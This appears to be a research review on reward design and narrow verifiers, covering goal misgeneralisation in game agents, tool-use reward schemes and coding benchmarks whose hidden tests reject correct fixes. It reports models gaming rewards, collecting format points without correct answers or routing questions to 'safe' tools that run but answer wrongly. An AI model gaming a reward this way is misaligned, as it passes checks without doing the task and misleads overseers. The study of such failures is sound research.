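The CoinRun agents avoided monsters in levels they had never seen, so they were not replaying a sequence. They had learned the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. Another of Langosco and colleagues' games is closer to an example of a habit that persists after it stops being useful. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them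 all before opening the last chest.

### Pong agents that watch the opponent

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer-controlled opponent keeps moving its paddle toward the ball's height, so the paddle's height roughly indicates the ball's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) reports that trained agents use the opponent's position to work out where to meet the ball. Some of the same researchers had found this a year earlier. The agents play worse if the experimenters hide the opponent or change how it moves. Maps of which parts of the screen influence the agent highlight the ball as well as both paddles, so an observer could easily conclude that the agent was following the ball.

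Delfosse and colleagues then altered other Atari games, mostly to make them easier. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and the altered version stops all the cars. The agents had trained with sticky actions, by then an established practice, so replaying a fixed sequence cannot explain their original scores. Even IMPALA, the conventional agent that handled the changes best overall, lost more than half its score in 10 of 15 games. About 130 people also each played one game and its altered version, and average human scores rose clearly in 13 of the 15 games.

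The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The researchers chose these 15 alterations partly because most agents did badly on them. The people also had 15 minutes with the altered game and could learn as they played, whereas the agents had stopped learning. But when the new version is easier for people, difficulty probably doesn't explain the agents' losses.

The Pong and CoinRun agents trained in narrow environments, since the opponent in Pong always followed the ball and the coin in CoinRun was always on the right. The verifiers were not narrow, because any way of returning the ball or reaching the coin earned the reward. These results are therefore direct evidence about collections of tasks in which some feature never changes, but they only indirectly support the worry about single-path rewards.

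### Agents that keep several solutions

*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested whether agents cope better with change if they have learned more than one way to do a task. Standard training tends to teach them only one. In a small square arena, nearly all the paths it produced ran straight from the starting corner to the goal, so one obstacle on that line could block them all.

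The SMERL method trains one network to behave in several ways, depending on a number it receives at the start of each attempt. A second network predicts this number from the states the agent visits. The agent gets a bonus when the number is easy to predict, so it learns a distinct behaviour for each number. The bonus applies only when the agent's score is close to the best known score (within 10% in the main experiments), so it isn't rewarded for behaving differently if it does the task badly.

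The researchers tested SMERL on three simulated robots, each with five learned behaviours. They put an obstacle in the robot's way, briefly pushed one of its joints, or switched off some of its motors for up to 100 time steps. SMERL tried each behaviour once in the changed environment and kept the one with the highest score.

The table shows one training run with HalfCheetah, a running robot that has to reach a nearby point. Its score is the negative of its distance from that point, summed over the attempt, so scores closer to zero are better.

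| Strength of the push | Behaviour that was best without a push | Best of the five behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −72 | −72 |
| 100 | −84 | −84 |
| 300 | −424 | −223 |
| 500 | −670 | −284 |
| 700 | −914 | −770 |
| 900 | −1,283 | −1,238 |

Having alternatives helped most with pushes of medium strength. At a strength of 500, the best behaviour was the one that had scored worst without a push, and a developer who kept only the top scorer would have discarded it. At 900, all five behaviours did badly. When HalfCheetah faced obstacles, the behaviour that had scored best without them remained the best at every obstacle height tested, so there was no need to switch.

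Across three training runs, SMERL was at least as robust as standard training for every robot and every kind of change. Part of the advantage came from having five tries. Standard training did better in nearly all the tests when it produced five behaviours and kept the best, even without a bonus for variety. SMERL still matched or beat that version.

Kumar and colleagues expect the method to work only if the best solution in the new situation would have scored nearly as well in the old one as the best solution there. This condition holds when a path is blocked and the detour is only slightly longer, but not when the change calls for something that was useless in training.

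Of the game and robot experiments here, only this one changed the reward to encourage several solutions to the same task. But it compared that reward with one that already allowed any route, not with one that rejected correct alternatives.

### Students who learned to repeat

In *Reinforcement-Induced Behavioral Stereotypy*, Schwartz (1982) rewarded students for pressing two keys four times each, in any order. Although 70 sequences would have worked, Schwartz reported that the students fell into repeating the same ones, and that this history of reward later made it harder for them to discover rules.

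Steele, Hayes and Brownstein (1990), in *Reinforcement, stereotypy, and rule discovery*, did not find the harmful effect. They first rewarded students for pressing keys in a particular sequence, which is closer to a single-path task. These students later solved as many problems as students with no training, in no more attempts. Students whose rewards did not depend on what they pressed became just as repetitive, so the repetition may come from doing the same task many times.

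Schwartz (1988), in *The Experimental Synthesis Of Behavior*, reported four more experiments in which previously rewarded patterns interfered with quite different tasks. The harm to rule discovery therefore remains in dispute and is a poor basis for predictions about AI agents.

There is better evidence that rewarding variety produces variety. Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, accept that people and animals vary their behaviour more when the reward depends on it, but doubt that reward strengthens variability itself. In their account, a response that has just earned a reward no longer earns one, so it weakens and others replace it.

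### What carries over to language models

The game agents had no prior knowledge and no written instructions. They could infer CoinRun's goal only from the reward, which was as consistent with "go right" as with "get the coin". A language model has been trained on text about coins and usually receives its task in words, and an instruction to collect the coin would remove the ambiguity. Failures like the one with the moved coin should therefore be less common in language-model agents. The figures of 4,000 levels and 2% of levels are also no guide to how many tasks, or how much variety, such an agent needs.

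But an instruction helps only if the agent keeps using it, and the reward does not ensure this if the usual routine earns just as much.

The testing methods carry over better. A tool that occasionally returns an error can disrupt a memorised sequence of calls, much as sticky actions disrupted the Brute. Before counting an agent's successes as adaptation, researchers should work out how often it would succeed if it ignored the change, as Armstrong and colleagues' run-right policy did. The easier Atari games also resemble the test in which Lv and colleagues offered agents a new tool that did the work of several old ones.

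SMERL's way of switching between solutions applies least well to agents that carry out real tasks. A simulated robot can fall over five times without harm, and a score after each attempt shows which behaviour worked. An agent that has sent a payment to the wrong person cannot simply try its next solution, so it has to work out beforehand which solution suits the situation.

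## Tool-use experiments that change only the reward

Several teams have trained small language models to call tools, changing only the reward between training runs. In one experiment, rewarding models for matching a reference path worked far worse than rewarding them for any working path. In another, it worked slightly better than rewarding only the final answer. The amount of useful feedback in each reward seems to explain much of the difference.

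### How a path-matching reward scores tool calls

The path-matching reward of Qian and colleagues adds up three scores for each step:

- Tool names: the number of names that the agent and the reference share, divided by the number that appear in either. The maximum is 1.
- Parameter names: the same fraction, worked out for each reference call and the agent's call that best matches it. The maximum is 1 per reference call.
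- Parameter values: one point for each value that is identical.

If the reference has $n$ calls with $k$ parameters in total, the highest possible sum is $1 + n + k$. An agent whose calls score $S$ in total then gets a reward of

$$R = 6 \times \frac{S}{1 + n + k} - 3$$

Correct formatting earns one more point. If a reference step looks up a traveller's flight by ID number and fetches the pound-to-euro exchange rate, it has two calls with three parameters, so the highest sum is 6.

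| The agent's calls | Tool names | Parameter names | Values | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both calls, in either order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Both calls, but pounds to dollars | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Flight lookup only | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Two different tools | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The reward does not depend on whether the calls run or whether the final answer is right. The agent can make calls in any order within a step but not across steps, because Qian and colleagues cut longer trajectories into single steps and train on each one separately. If the reference has the flight lookup in step one and the exchange rate lookup in step two, an agent that fetches the rate first gets −3. Each step also starts from the reference's history, so the agent never has to deal with the results of its own earlier choices. *PEARL* (2026) uses a reward that is stricter about order. It compares each tool in a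 plan with the tool at the same position in the reference, so swapping two independent steps in a four-step plan would halve the reward.

Training with path matching still improved the models. On the function-calling benchmark BFCL, it raised the score of the open 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B from 41.97% to 58.38%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 4,000 examples gave 36.53%. A 3-billion-parameter version also improved from 52.0% to 60.0% at answering questions with a web search tool, although only the final answer counted in that test.

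Qian and colleagues then made the matching stricter. In the strictest version, the agent earned credit only if its whole set of calls was identical to the reference. The BFCL score fell from 46.20% to 36.72% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 44.10% to 35.95% for a Llama model with 3 billion, but only from 52.98% to 51.40% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. All the versions use the same reference calls and differ mainly in how much credit a nearly correct attempt gets. The team attributes the decline to the loss of feedback from partial credit.

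### Questions that need up to six calls

Kulkarni and colleagues compared this path-matching reward with an outcome reward and with their own reward, TIER, which uses no reference path. TIER adds up four parts and rescales the total to run from 0 to 1:

- Format (1 point): a program can read the output as a list of calls.
- Schema (up to 3 points): the tools exist, and the parameters have the right names and types of data. Each mismatch costs a quarter of a point.
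- Execution (1 point): every call runs without an error.
- Answer (5 points): the final result is correct.

The answer counted for half the reward because, when it counted for less, the models learned to collect the other points without answering correctly. The outcome reward depended only on the format and the answer.

All the training runs started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The team's benchmark, DepthBench, has 1,710 questions and 163 working tools. Some questions have no suitable tool, so the right response is to make no call, while others need up to six calls. The team trained on 944 questions and tested on 766, and no tool appeared in both sets. The model writes its whole chain of calls in one response, using placeholders for the results of earlier calls.

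The table shows the percentage of test questions that each trained model got right. The number of questions at each level follows from the percentages and the total of 766.

| Calls needed | Test questions | Outcome reward | Path matching | TIER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 98.04 | 92.16 | 98.04 |
| 1 | 480 | 94.38 | 90.00 | 99.38 |
| 2 | 95 | 1.25 | 14.74 | 97.89 |
| 3 | 75 | 3.33 | 17.33 | 100.00 |
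| 4 | 45 | 0.00 | 24.44 | 93.33 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 90.00 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 90.00 |

The drop to 0% is less certain than it looks because each of the two deepest levels has only ten questions. If the path-matching model could still solve 24% of five-call questions, it would fail all ten about 6% of the time. But chance cannot explain the gap between TIER and the other two rewards.

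### Whether path matching caused the collapse

Kulkarni and colleagues argue that path matching fails on long tasks because it penalises correct alternatives, which become more common as the number of steps grows. In one of their examples, a user asks for Japanese restaurants in San Diego with ratings above 4.2. The agent can filter by cuisine first or by rating first, and TIER gives both orders full marks.

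Applied to the whole chain, Qian and colleagues' formula would give the stored order a score of 3 and the other order about 1.67, because two placeholders in the other order refer to different earlier results. An agent that follows the stored order but searches the wrong city would get about 2.33, so the formula would rank its wrong answer above the other order's right one.

However, the team's ablation, which removed parts of TIER one at a time, suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Neither reduced version in the table uses a reference path, and both include the format and answer checks.

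| Calls needed | Path matching | TIER without the execution check | TIER without the schema check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.16 | 98.04 | 98.04 |
| 1 | 90.00 | 95.21 | 87.29 |
| 2 | 14.74 | 14.74 | 12.63 |
| 3 | 17.33 | 20.00 | 6.67 |
| 4 | 24.44 | 22.22 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

TIER without the execution check gives every correct solution full reward, but its results on tasks with more than one call are almost the same as path matching's. A model can therefore fail in this way even when correct alternatives aren't penalized. Path matching also lacks an execution check and, unlike this version of TIER, has no answer check, so the missing checks could account for much of its failure.

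Other results support this. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved none of the questions that needed two or more calls, so at first it probably produced very few correct alternatives for a reward to penalise. Three worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy on two-call questions to 72.12%, which suggests that part of the difficulty was learning to write out a chain of calls. If the second call needs the result of the first, only one order is possible, so penalties for reordering cannot explain much of the failure on two-call questions.

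The TIER model also did better on NestFUL, a benchmark of nested tool calls, where it matched the reference calls exactly in 68.4% of cases, compared with 47.6% for the path-matching model. If the main problem with path matching were that it held the model too closely to reference paths, the path-matching model should have done relatively well on this measure.

TIER without the schema check failed for a different reason. In the training logs, the model sent most questions to a few "safe" tools that reliably ran but did not give the right answer. The model learned this fixed routine even though the reward did not specify a solution path.

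A more decisive experiment would add TIER's execution and answer checks to the path-matching reward. If the model still collapsed on long chains, the reference path would be the likely cause.

### Strict and loose matching in maths problems

*MENTOR* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that experiment because all three rewards it compared checked the final answer. The researchers trained four small student models on maths problems with 12 calculator tools. The teacher, a much larger model called Qwen3-235B, supplied about 1,270 correct reference solutions. The outcome reward checked only the answer. Strict matching added a bonus if the student's whole trajectory matched the teacher's exactly, including the tools, their order and the values passed to them. The looser reward added a bonus for using the same set of tools, in any order and any number of times, and a smaller bonus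 if every call ran without an error.

The looser reward still depends on the reference. It gives 0.7 for the right answer, 0.3 for using the same tools as the reference and 0.1 for valid calls. A student that finds a square root with the "power" tool when the teacher used "sqrt" gets 0.8 instead of 1.1, even though its answer is correct.

The table gives average scores on six maths tests and on three sets of factual questions. The factual questions required a search tool that the students had not used in training.

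| Student | Maths: outcome only | Maths: strict | Maths: same tools | Factual: outcome only | Factual: strict | Factual: same tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.69 | 6.95 | 9.89 | 7.59 | 6.39 | 8.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.13 | 26.64 | 28.63 | 18.89 | 19.10 | 20.73 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.62 | 38.94 | 40.90 | 18.18 | 18.42 | 19.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.19 | 45.77 | 48.26 | 34.81 | 34.66 | 35.44 |

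In maths, strict matching beat the outcome reward for every student, though by less than 0.6 points. On the factual questions, it beat the outcome reward for two students and did worse for the other two. On BFCL, strict matching beat the outcome reward for three of the four students, and the looser reward beat it by about 0.6 points for all four. Rewarding one exact path therefore did little or no harm here when the students also earned reward for the right answer.

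The students' behaviour in training helps to explain this. Under the outcome reward, they used tools less and less. Strict matching kept them using tools, but they still made invalid calls, such as calls with malformed arguments. Invalid calls matter a great deal for small models. Before training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 73.2% when all its calls were valid and 43.4% when one was not, whereas the teacher's accuracy barely differed between the two cases.

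The invalid calls seem to have come more from the missing validity check than from the strict matching. When Choi and colleagues added the check to strict matching, the rate of invalid calls quickly fell to near zero. The next table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-7B's scores.

| Reward, in addition to the answer check | Maths | BFCL | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict matching | 26.37 | 29.92 | 15.61 |
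| Strict matching and validity check | 26.82 | 30.47 | 18.19 |
| Same tools and validity check | 27.95 | 31.52 | 21.08 |

The validity check closes between 28% and 47% of the gap between strict matching and the looser reward. Requiring the same set of tools instead of the exact path adds another 1.1 to 2.9 points. This is the most direct evidence here that path matching itself lowers scores. The effect is modest, and it is uncertain because each row comes from a single training run. Strict matching scored 15.61 on factual questions in this comparison but 19.10 in the main results, a larger difference than the one between strict and loose matching.

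Choi and colleagues tried four other ways of comparing the student's tools with the teacher's. One required the teacher's order but ignored the values passed to the tools. Another allowed any order but required the same number of calls to each tool. Rewarding the student for using the same set of tools as the teacher beat all four by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Versions that allowed any order also did worse, so the advantage did not come only from ignoring order.

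### Mixed rewards

Xu and colleagues use a mixed reward in *EnvFactory* because neither a reference path nor an end state is enough to judge an attempt. A reference path undervalues correct attempts that reorder independent lookups or change a harmless setting, such as the maximum number of search results. But lookups leave no trace in the database, so the end state does not show whether the agent made the ones it needed. The mixed reward is

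$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1 - \alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}}$$

where $R_{\text{traj}}$ measures similarity to the reference calls, $R_{\text{state}}$ measures whether the end state is right and $P_{\text{length}}$ penalises unnecessarily long sequences. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set how much each part counts.

The team trained models with five values of $\alpha$. An even mix of path and end-state rewards did best on BFCL, with a peak accuracy of 41.38%, and rewarding only the path or only the end state did worse. As in the other experiments, the reference path seems to have provided useful guidance.

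Once most rollouts follow the reference, training with the mix discourages a correct alternative as strongly as if it were wrong. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the length penalty is zero, and an attempt reaches the right end state by a route that half matches the reference. It gets 0.75, while an attempt that follows the reference gets 1. If six of eight rollouts follow the reference and two take the other route, GRPO gives each of those two an advantage of −1.73. They would get the same advantage if their reward were 0, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. Partial credit does help an alternative when the other rollouts are failing. The same applies to the "power" and "sqrt" example under Choi and colleagues' reward.

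*Guided by Trajectories* (2026) has a separately trained model score the quality of the trajectory, but counts that score only if the final answer is right, so a wrong attempt cannot earn credit by looking like a good one. *Synthesize and Reward* penalises extra tool calls but leaves some slack, because a flat penalty would punish agents for gathering information they need on complex tasks.

*StateAlign* (2026) still requires particular tools and arguments, but its tasks also include situations where the agent should ask the user, look something up, stop or decline. If the agent carries out the main action before it has the information it needs, the attempt ends with a reward of zero. Here, training can check the agent's calls against stored ones and also reward it for recognising when not to act.

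### Guidance, freedom and judgment

These small models rarely found a correct path without feedback on their steps, so letting them take any path was not enough. Exact matching provided some of that feedback but gave too little credit to other correct solutions. Rewards that gave feedback on individual steps and accepted more than one way of completing them worked best.

These results all concern accuracy. A model that fails a six-call question may be unable to write the chain of calls, so its failure does not show that it would keep to a familiar chain in the wrong situation. On DepthBench, the model also commits to all its calls before seeing any result, so it cannot change course. Unlike later tests, none of these experiments trained an agent on one order of tools and then reversed that order.

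These experiments come closest to measuring judgment with BFCL's test of whether a model declines to call a tool when no available tool is relevant. Kulkarni and colleagues' results appear to count strongly against path matching. The path-matching model declined in only 0.81% of cases, compared with 79.08% before training, 83.56% for the outcome reward and 87.65% for TIER. Its score on multi-turn conversations also fell, from 33.38% to 0.38%.

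But path matching does not always make models less able to decline. Qian and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter model declined in 76.68% of cases after path-matching training on different data, up from 62.66%. In Kulkarni and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning, which also shows the model one fixed path per question, produced the highest rate, 90.33%. Models can also lose the ability to decline for reasons unrelated to a reference path. When Qian and colleagues added a reward for longer reasoning, their smallest model's rate fell from 56.44% to 4.52%.

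Choi and colleagues report a possible sign of rigidity. On unfamiliar tasks, the student trained with strict matching repeated tool calls more than the one trained with the outcome reward. They think this may reflect difficulty responding to failures, but they counted calls per question and did not test what the student did after a particular error.

The choice of training tasks can matter as much as the reward. Kulkarni and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with TIER on ToolACE, which has about 26,000 tools but only 10,000 examples, so most tools appear at most once. The model then scored 24.12% on BFCL's multi-turn conversations, compared with 39.12% after training on DepthBench. They attribute the lower score to the model learning to use each tool "too rigidly" to cope with new arguments. If so, the rigidity came from the lack of varied examples for each tool, since the main reward was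 the same in both cases.

The students and the models in the TIER experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger models. A stronger model finds more correct solutions on its own, so it should need less guidance from a reference path. It would also produce more correct alternatives that a path-matching reward would penalise, so strict matching could do more harm than it did here.

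## Coding tasks whose hidden tests reject correct solutions

Coding tasks often reward similarity to a reference path by accident, whereas the researchers in the tool-use experiments did so deliberately. Developers build many training tasks for coding agents from the history of public software projects, and the tests that accompanied an old bug fix sometimes check details specific to that fix. An agent that fixes the bug another way then gets no reward.

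### How often the tests are at fault

A typical task begins with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request posted on a project's page. A developer later resolved the issue by changing the code and adding tests for the change. To turn this into a task, builders restore the code to its state before the fix, show the agent the issue and hide the tests. The agent's patch (its set of code changes) has to make the new tests pass without breaking the old ones. Builders usually check only that the developer's fix, called the reference fix, passes the tests and that the unrepaired code fails them. This shows that an agent can earn the reward, but not that every correct fix will earn it.

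OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a review of 138 problems from the benchmark that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests enforced implementation details that the problem description did not specify, and in 18.8% they checked for extra functions that the description did not request. The remaining 5.1% had other faults. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to avoid such faults, by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and keeping 500.

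The audit covered only problems that a strong model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the roughly 82 flawed problems it found make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems.

One such task comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted its diagram generator to read type hints, so that a parameter declared as a string would appear as one in the diagram. The developer who resolved the issue wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the new test file imports. If an agent adds the same feature but calls its helper `read_type_hint`, the import fails, no test in the file runs, and the agent gets 0 even if its diagrams are correct.

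The other common fault is that the tests check for fixes the problem description doesn't mention. In one problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original developer fixed three bugs in one function at once. The tests cover all three bugs but the description covers only one, so models often fixed that one and failed.

A model can still pass such tests if it remembers what the original developer did. In a problem from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly request. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of this name around version 4.1 or 4.2 and decided to implement it, noting that "Hidden tests will check new behavior." OpenAI gives this as an example of contamination, where a model has seen a problem or its solution in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company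 considered almost impossible. The case doesn't show that reinforcement learning taught the model to think about hidden tests.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%, which includes both tasks whose tests reject correct solutions and tasks whose tests are so thin that incomplete fixes pass.

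These faults are common because developers write tests to confirm a specific change, not to define what any correct solution must do. They also settle many details in conversations that the task description leaves out. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes tasks whose instructions refer to private Slack discussions, and tests that expect the original developer's typos in the output.

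### An audit of a training collection

Flawed tasks give models the wrong score in a benchmark, and can also change the models when used for training. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 training tasks built the same way.

Two AI systems, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judged every assertion in the new tests. An assertion is a single check, such as comparing an error message with the expected text. The systems saw the issue, the tests, the reference fix and the surrounding code, but not how often models solved the task. If either system suspected that an assertion could reject a correct fix, both wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference in the suspicious detail. The tests were then run on it.

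A task counted as having a false negative only if the tests rejected an alternative fix and the system that wrote the fix considered it a reasonable reading of the issue. The systems also reviewed each other's fixes and debated them on 374 tasks, mostly ones where they disagreed or were unsure. This cleared 171 of those tasks.

The audit found hidden tests that reject correct solutions in 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks it judged, or 55%. In about half of these 1,091 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue had not requested. Tests that required unspecified interfaces (such as the name of a function), exact strings or arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

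Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative fix, but whether that fix is reasonable is a judgment, so two members of the team checked a sample without knowing the audit's verdicts. They agreed that the issue and existing code left the tested detail open for 33 of 45 flagged assertions. Of 30 unflagged assertions, one reviewer thought the detail was open in three and the other thought it was open in one. The 55% figure is therefore probably somewhat too high, although the audit clearly found a real problem.

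The audit was cheap compared with the prices Barber and Denain heard for new tasks. Zhang and colleagues put the minimum cost at $1.30 per task, not counting some of the GPT system's work. GPT-6.1 Sol's first reading, done without running any alternative fixes, matched the final verdict on 95% of tasks.

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a lower rate in three other collections. They had a Qwen model write patches that were correct but different from the reference, and patches that were plausible but wrong, and scored both kinds with the program that computes the training reward. Of 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual check, 17.6% had over-restrictive tests (8% in R2E-Gym, 18% in Scale-SWE and 23% in SWE-rebench). Another 6.9% had sound tests but issues that left out a legitimate requirement. They gave each task only one verdict, even if it had several faults. The difference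 from 55% therefore reflects both the collections and the way of counting.

Liu and colleagues give an example from a program that manages Linux machines on Microsoft's cloud. A user reported that its help text left out an option for showing the configuration. The original developer changed the `usage()` function to return the help text as a string instead of printing it, and the only new test checks that string. A patch that adds the missing option but still prints the text solves the user's problem, but it fails the test and gets a reward of 0.

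The builders could state in the issue that `usage()` must return a string. Liu and colleagues dropped these tasks instead, because adding such requirements would turn "fix this bug" into "reproduce this implementation". They rewrote an issue only when the missing requirement concerned behaviour a user would notice.

Zhang and colleagues repaired 184 of their tasks by stating the missing requirement. In one task, a user had reported that deleting a nonexistent permission raised no error, and the tests required a specific error message. The untrained model failed all eight attempts at this task, but succeeded in seven of eight after the team added a sentence giving the message. Across the repaired tasks that the team measured both before and after the repair, the model averaged 2.1 more successes per eight attempts afterward. Its average did not change on unrepaired tasks that the team measured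 again.

A repaired task can still have a narrow verifier. The tests in this example still accept only one error message, but the instructions now specify it, so the agent doesn't have to guess. A solution with a different message is now incorrect, and rejecting it is no longer a false negative.

### Tasks that the model never solves

Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by having Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, attempt each task eight times. They then examined a sample of 512 original tasks. The table gives the share with false negatives under several definitions. The main definition excludes tasks that the team could repair.

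| Definition of a flawed task | Never solved | Solved in one to seven of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Main definition | 74% | 20% |
| Including tasks that the team repaired | 83% | 28% |
| Only verdicts that both AI systems upheld | 68% | 13% |

In the larger pool from which the sample came, human annotators' labels from an earlier project showed a similar contrast of 61% to 21%. *The Verification Horizon* also reports that, in a different collection, low-quality tasks were much more common among those that a model never solved.

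One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suspected that a task with a zero pass rate was faulty, and for a model of this size that suspicion is usually right. However, the team's training experiment suggests that dropping the never-solved tasks does not solve most of the problem.

### Training with and without the flawed tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks:

- Original: tasks with their original issues and tests. The model had never solved 77 of them and sometimes solved the other 435.
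- Filtered: the same 435 tasks, with 77 more sometimes-solved tasks in place of the never-solved ones.
- Audited: tasks that had passed the audit, with the same numbers of never-solved and sometimes-solved tasks as the original set.
- Audited with extra tests: the audited tasks, with added tests to catch wrong patches.

They trained three models on each set, using GRPO and a different random seed each time. Training lasted 80 steps, each with eight rollouts on 16 tasks. They then tested the models on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro. None of these tasks came from a software project used in training. The table shows the average percentage of attempts that succeeded, and the gain over the untrained model averaged across both benchmarks.

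| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 53.8 | – |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 | +1.4 |
| Filtered | 61.3 | 51.4 | +0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 | +3.9 |
| Audited with extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 | +4.5 |

Training on the audited set produced scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than training on the original set. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the three audited runs gained 5.1, 2.8 and 4.0 points, and the three original runs gained 0.4, 2.3 and 1.5. If the choice of set made no difference, all three audited runs would still score higher than all three original runs about one time in 20 by chance. The evidence is therefore moderate, and it comes from one model and one collection.

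The gap appeared late in training. On 100 separate tasks that the team used to monitor progress, models trained on the original set peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80. Models trained on the audited set finished at 53.0%. The main table uses the best checkpoint of each run, so it does not show the drop from 52.5% to 48.0%.

Only 42 tasks in the audited set had a repaired issue, so the experiment mostly shows the effect of replacing flawed tasks with better ones, not of repairing them.

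Dropping the never-solved tasks did not help on average, though this result depends partly on one bad run. Without that run, the filtered set's gain would be 2.3 points, slightly more than the original set's but well below the audited set's 3.9. The filtered set produced the highest reward during training, so a developer choosing by training reward would have picked it.

The reason is that a task on which every rollout fails gives GRPO no training signal. In the three runs on the original set, 2,365 groups of rollouts had mixed rewards and could affect the model. Of these, only 21 came from flawed tasks that the model had never solved before training, while 461 came from flawed tasks that it had sometimes solved. The filter removes the never-solved tasks, which make up 57 of the 142 flawed tasks but produced only about 4% of the flawed tasks' mixed-reward groups.

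The audited set also differed in its never-solved tasks, which were hard but fair, and the model began to solve some of them during training. Never-solved tasks supplied 6.9% of the groups with mixed rewards in the audited set, compared with 2.6% in the original set. Zhang and colleagues could not separate the benefit of the hard but fair tasks from the benefit of removing misleading rewards.

Two other teams saw better results after removing poor tasks. Liu and colleagues trained one model on 7,500 tasks that had passed their audit, some with rewritten issues, and another on 7,500 tasks drawn mostly from those that had failed. The first model did better at all five points where they compared the two, though in a single run. A model trained on the Qwen Team's filtered tasks improved more on SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual benchmark than one trained on unfiltered tasks, but about equally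 on SWE-bench Verified. Both teams removed tasks with several kinds of fault, so neither result isolates the effect of tests that reject correct solutions.

### Flaws in the benchmarks used for testing

Some hidden tests in the benchmarks used for the main comparison also reject correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues assume that this affects all their models equally, but it might not. If training on the original tasks taught a model to reproduce developers' own choices, that model would pass more of the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified. The measured advantage of the audited set would then be smaller than its true advantage.

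SWE-Bench Pro offers a partial check because the team used a version with many faults already repaired. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In 141 of these, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions did not state. Another 247 had defects in the grading setup, so not all 480 tasks had unfair tests.

Dan and colleagues checked each instruction they revised by having a second engineer solve the task from the text alone and pass the hidden tests. The best system now solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, so few of them can still be impossible. The audited set's advantage was about as large on this cleaner benchmark as on SWE-bench Verified, so flawed test scores probably do not explain it. This check is not conclusive, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways, such as programming languages.

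### What a flawed test teaches

Hidden tests that reject every reasonable fix mostly waste computing time. If they reject only some, they can mislead the model, because training then favors correct patches that match an unstated detail over correct patches that don't.

In one task from pandas, a data-analysis library, the issue proposed phasing out one way of passing text to a function but did not say how the warning to users should read. The hidden test requires the original developer's wording. In one group of eight rollouts, all added a warning. Two reproduced the original sentence and passed, while four others failed only the wording test.

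GRPO therefore gives the four patches with a differently worded warning the same negative advantage as a patch that does not work. Training makes the original sentence more likely but teaches the model nothing about how to phase out a feature. Since pandas is public, the model probably produced the sentence from memory, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`.

Another task rewards an agent for doing more than the user asked for. It comes from Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. The user asked for one function to return long lists in pages, but a hidden test requires a second function to do so too. In 30 of 40 rollouts, the patch failed only the test of the second function. Only one rollout changed that function, and it was the only one to earn a reward. The other seven rollouts in its group earned nothing, so the training signal favoured the unrequested change.

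Zhang and colleagues estimated how often this happens by removing the suspicious assertions and rerunning the remaining tests on unrewarded patches. They could do this fully for 20 of the flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved. Of 515 unrewarded patches, 153 (30%) then passed. Of the 49 groups with mixed rewards, 26 contained at least one such patch, so training in those groups discouraged a patch that had failed only on details the agent was never told. Some of these patches may have had other faults that the remaining tests did not catch.

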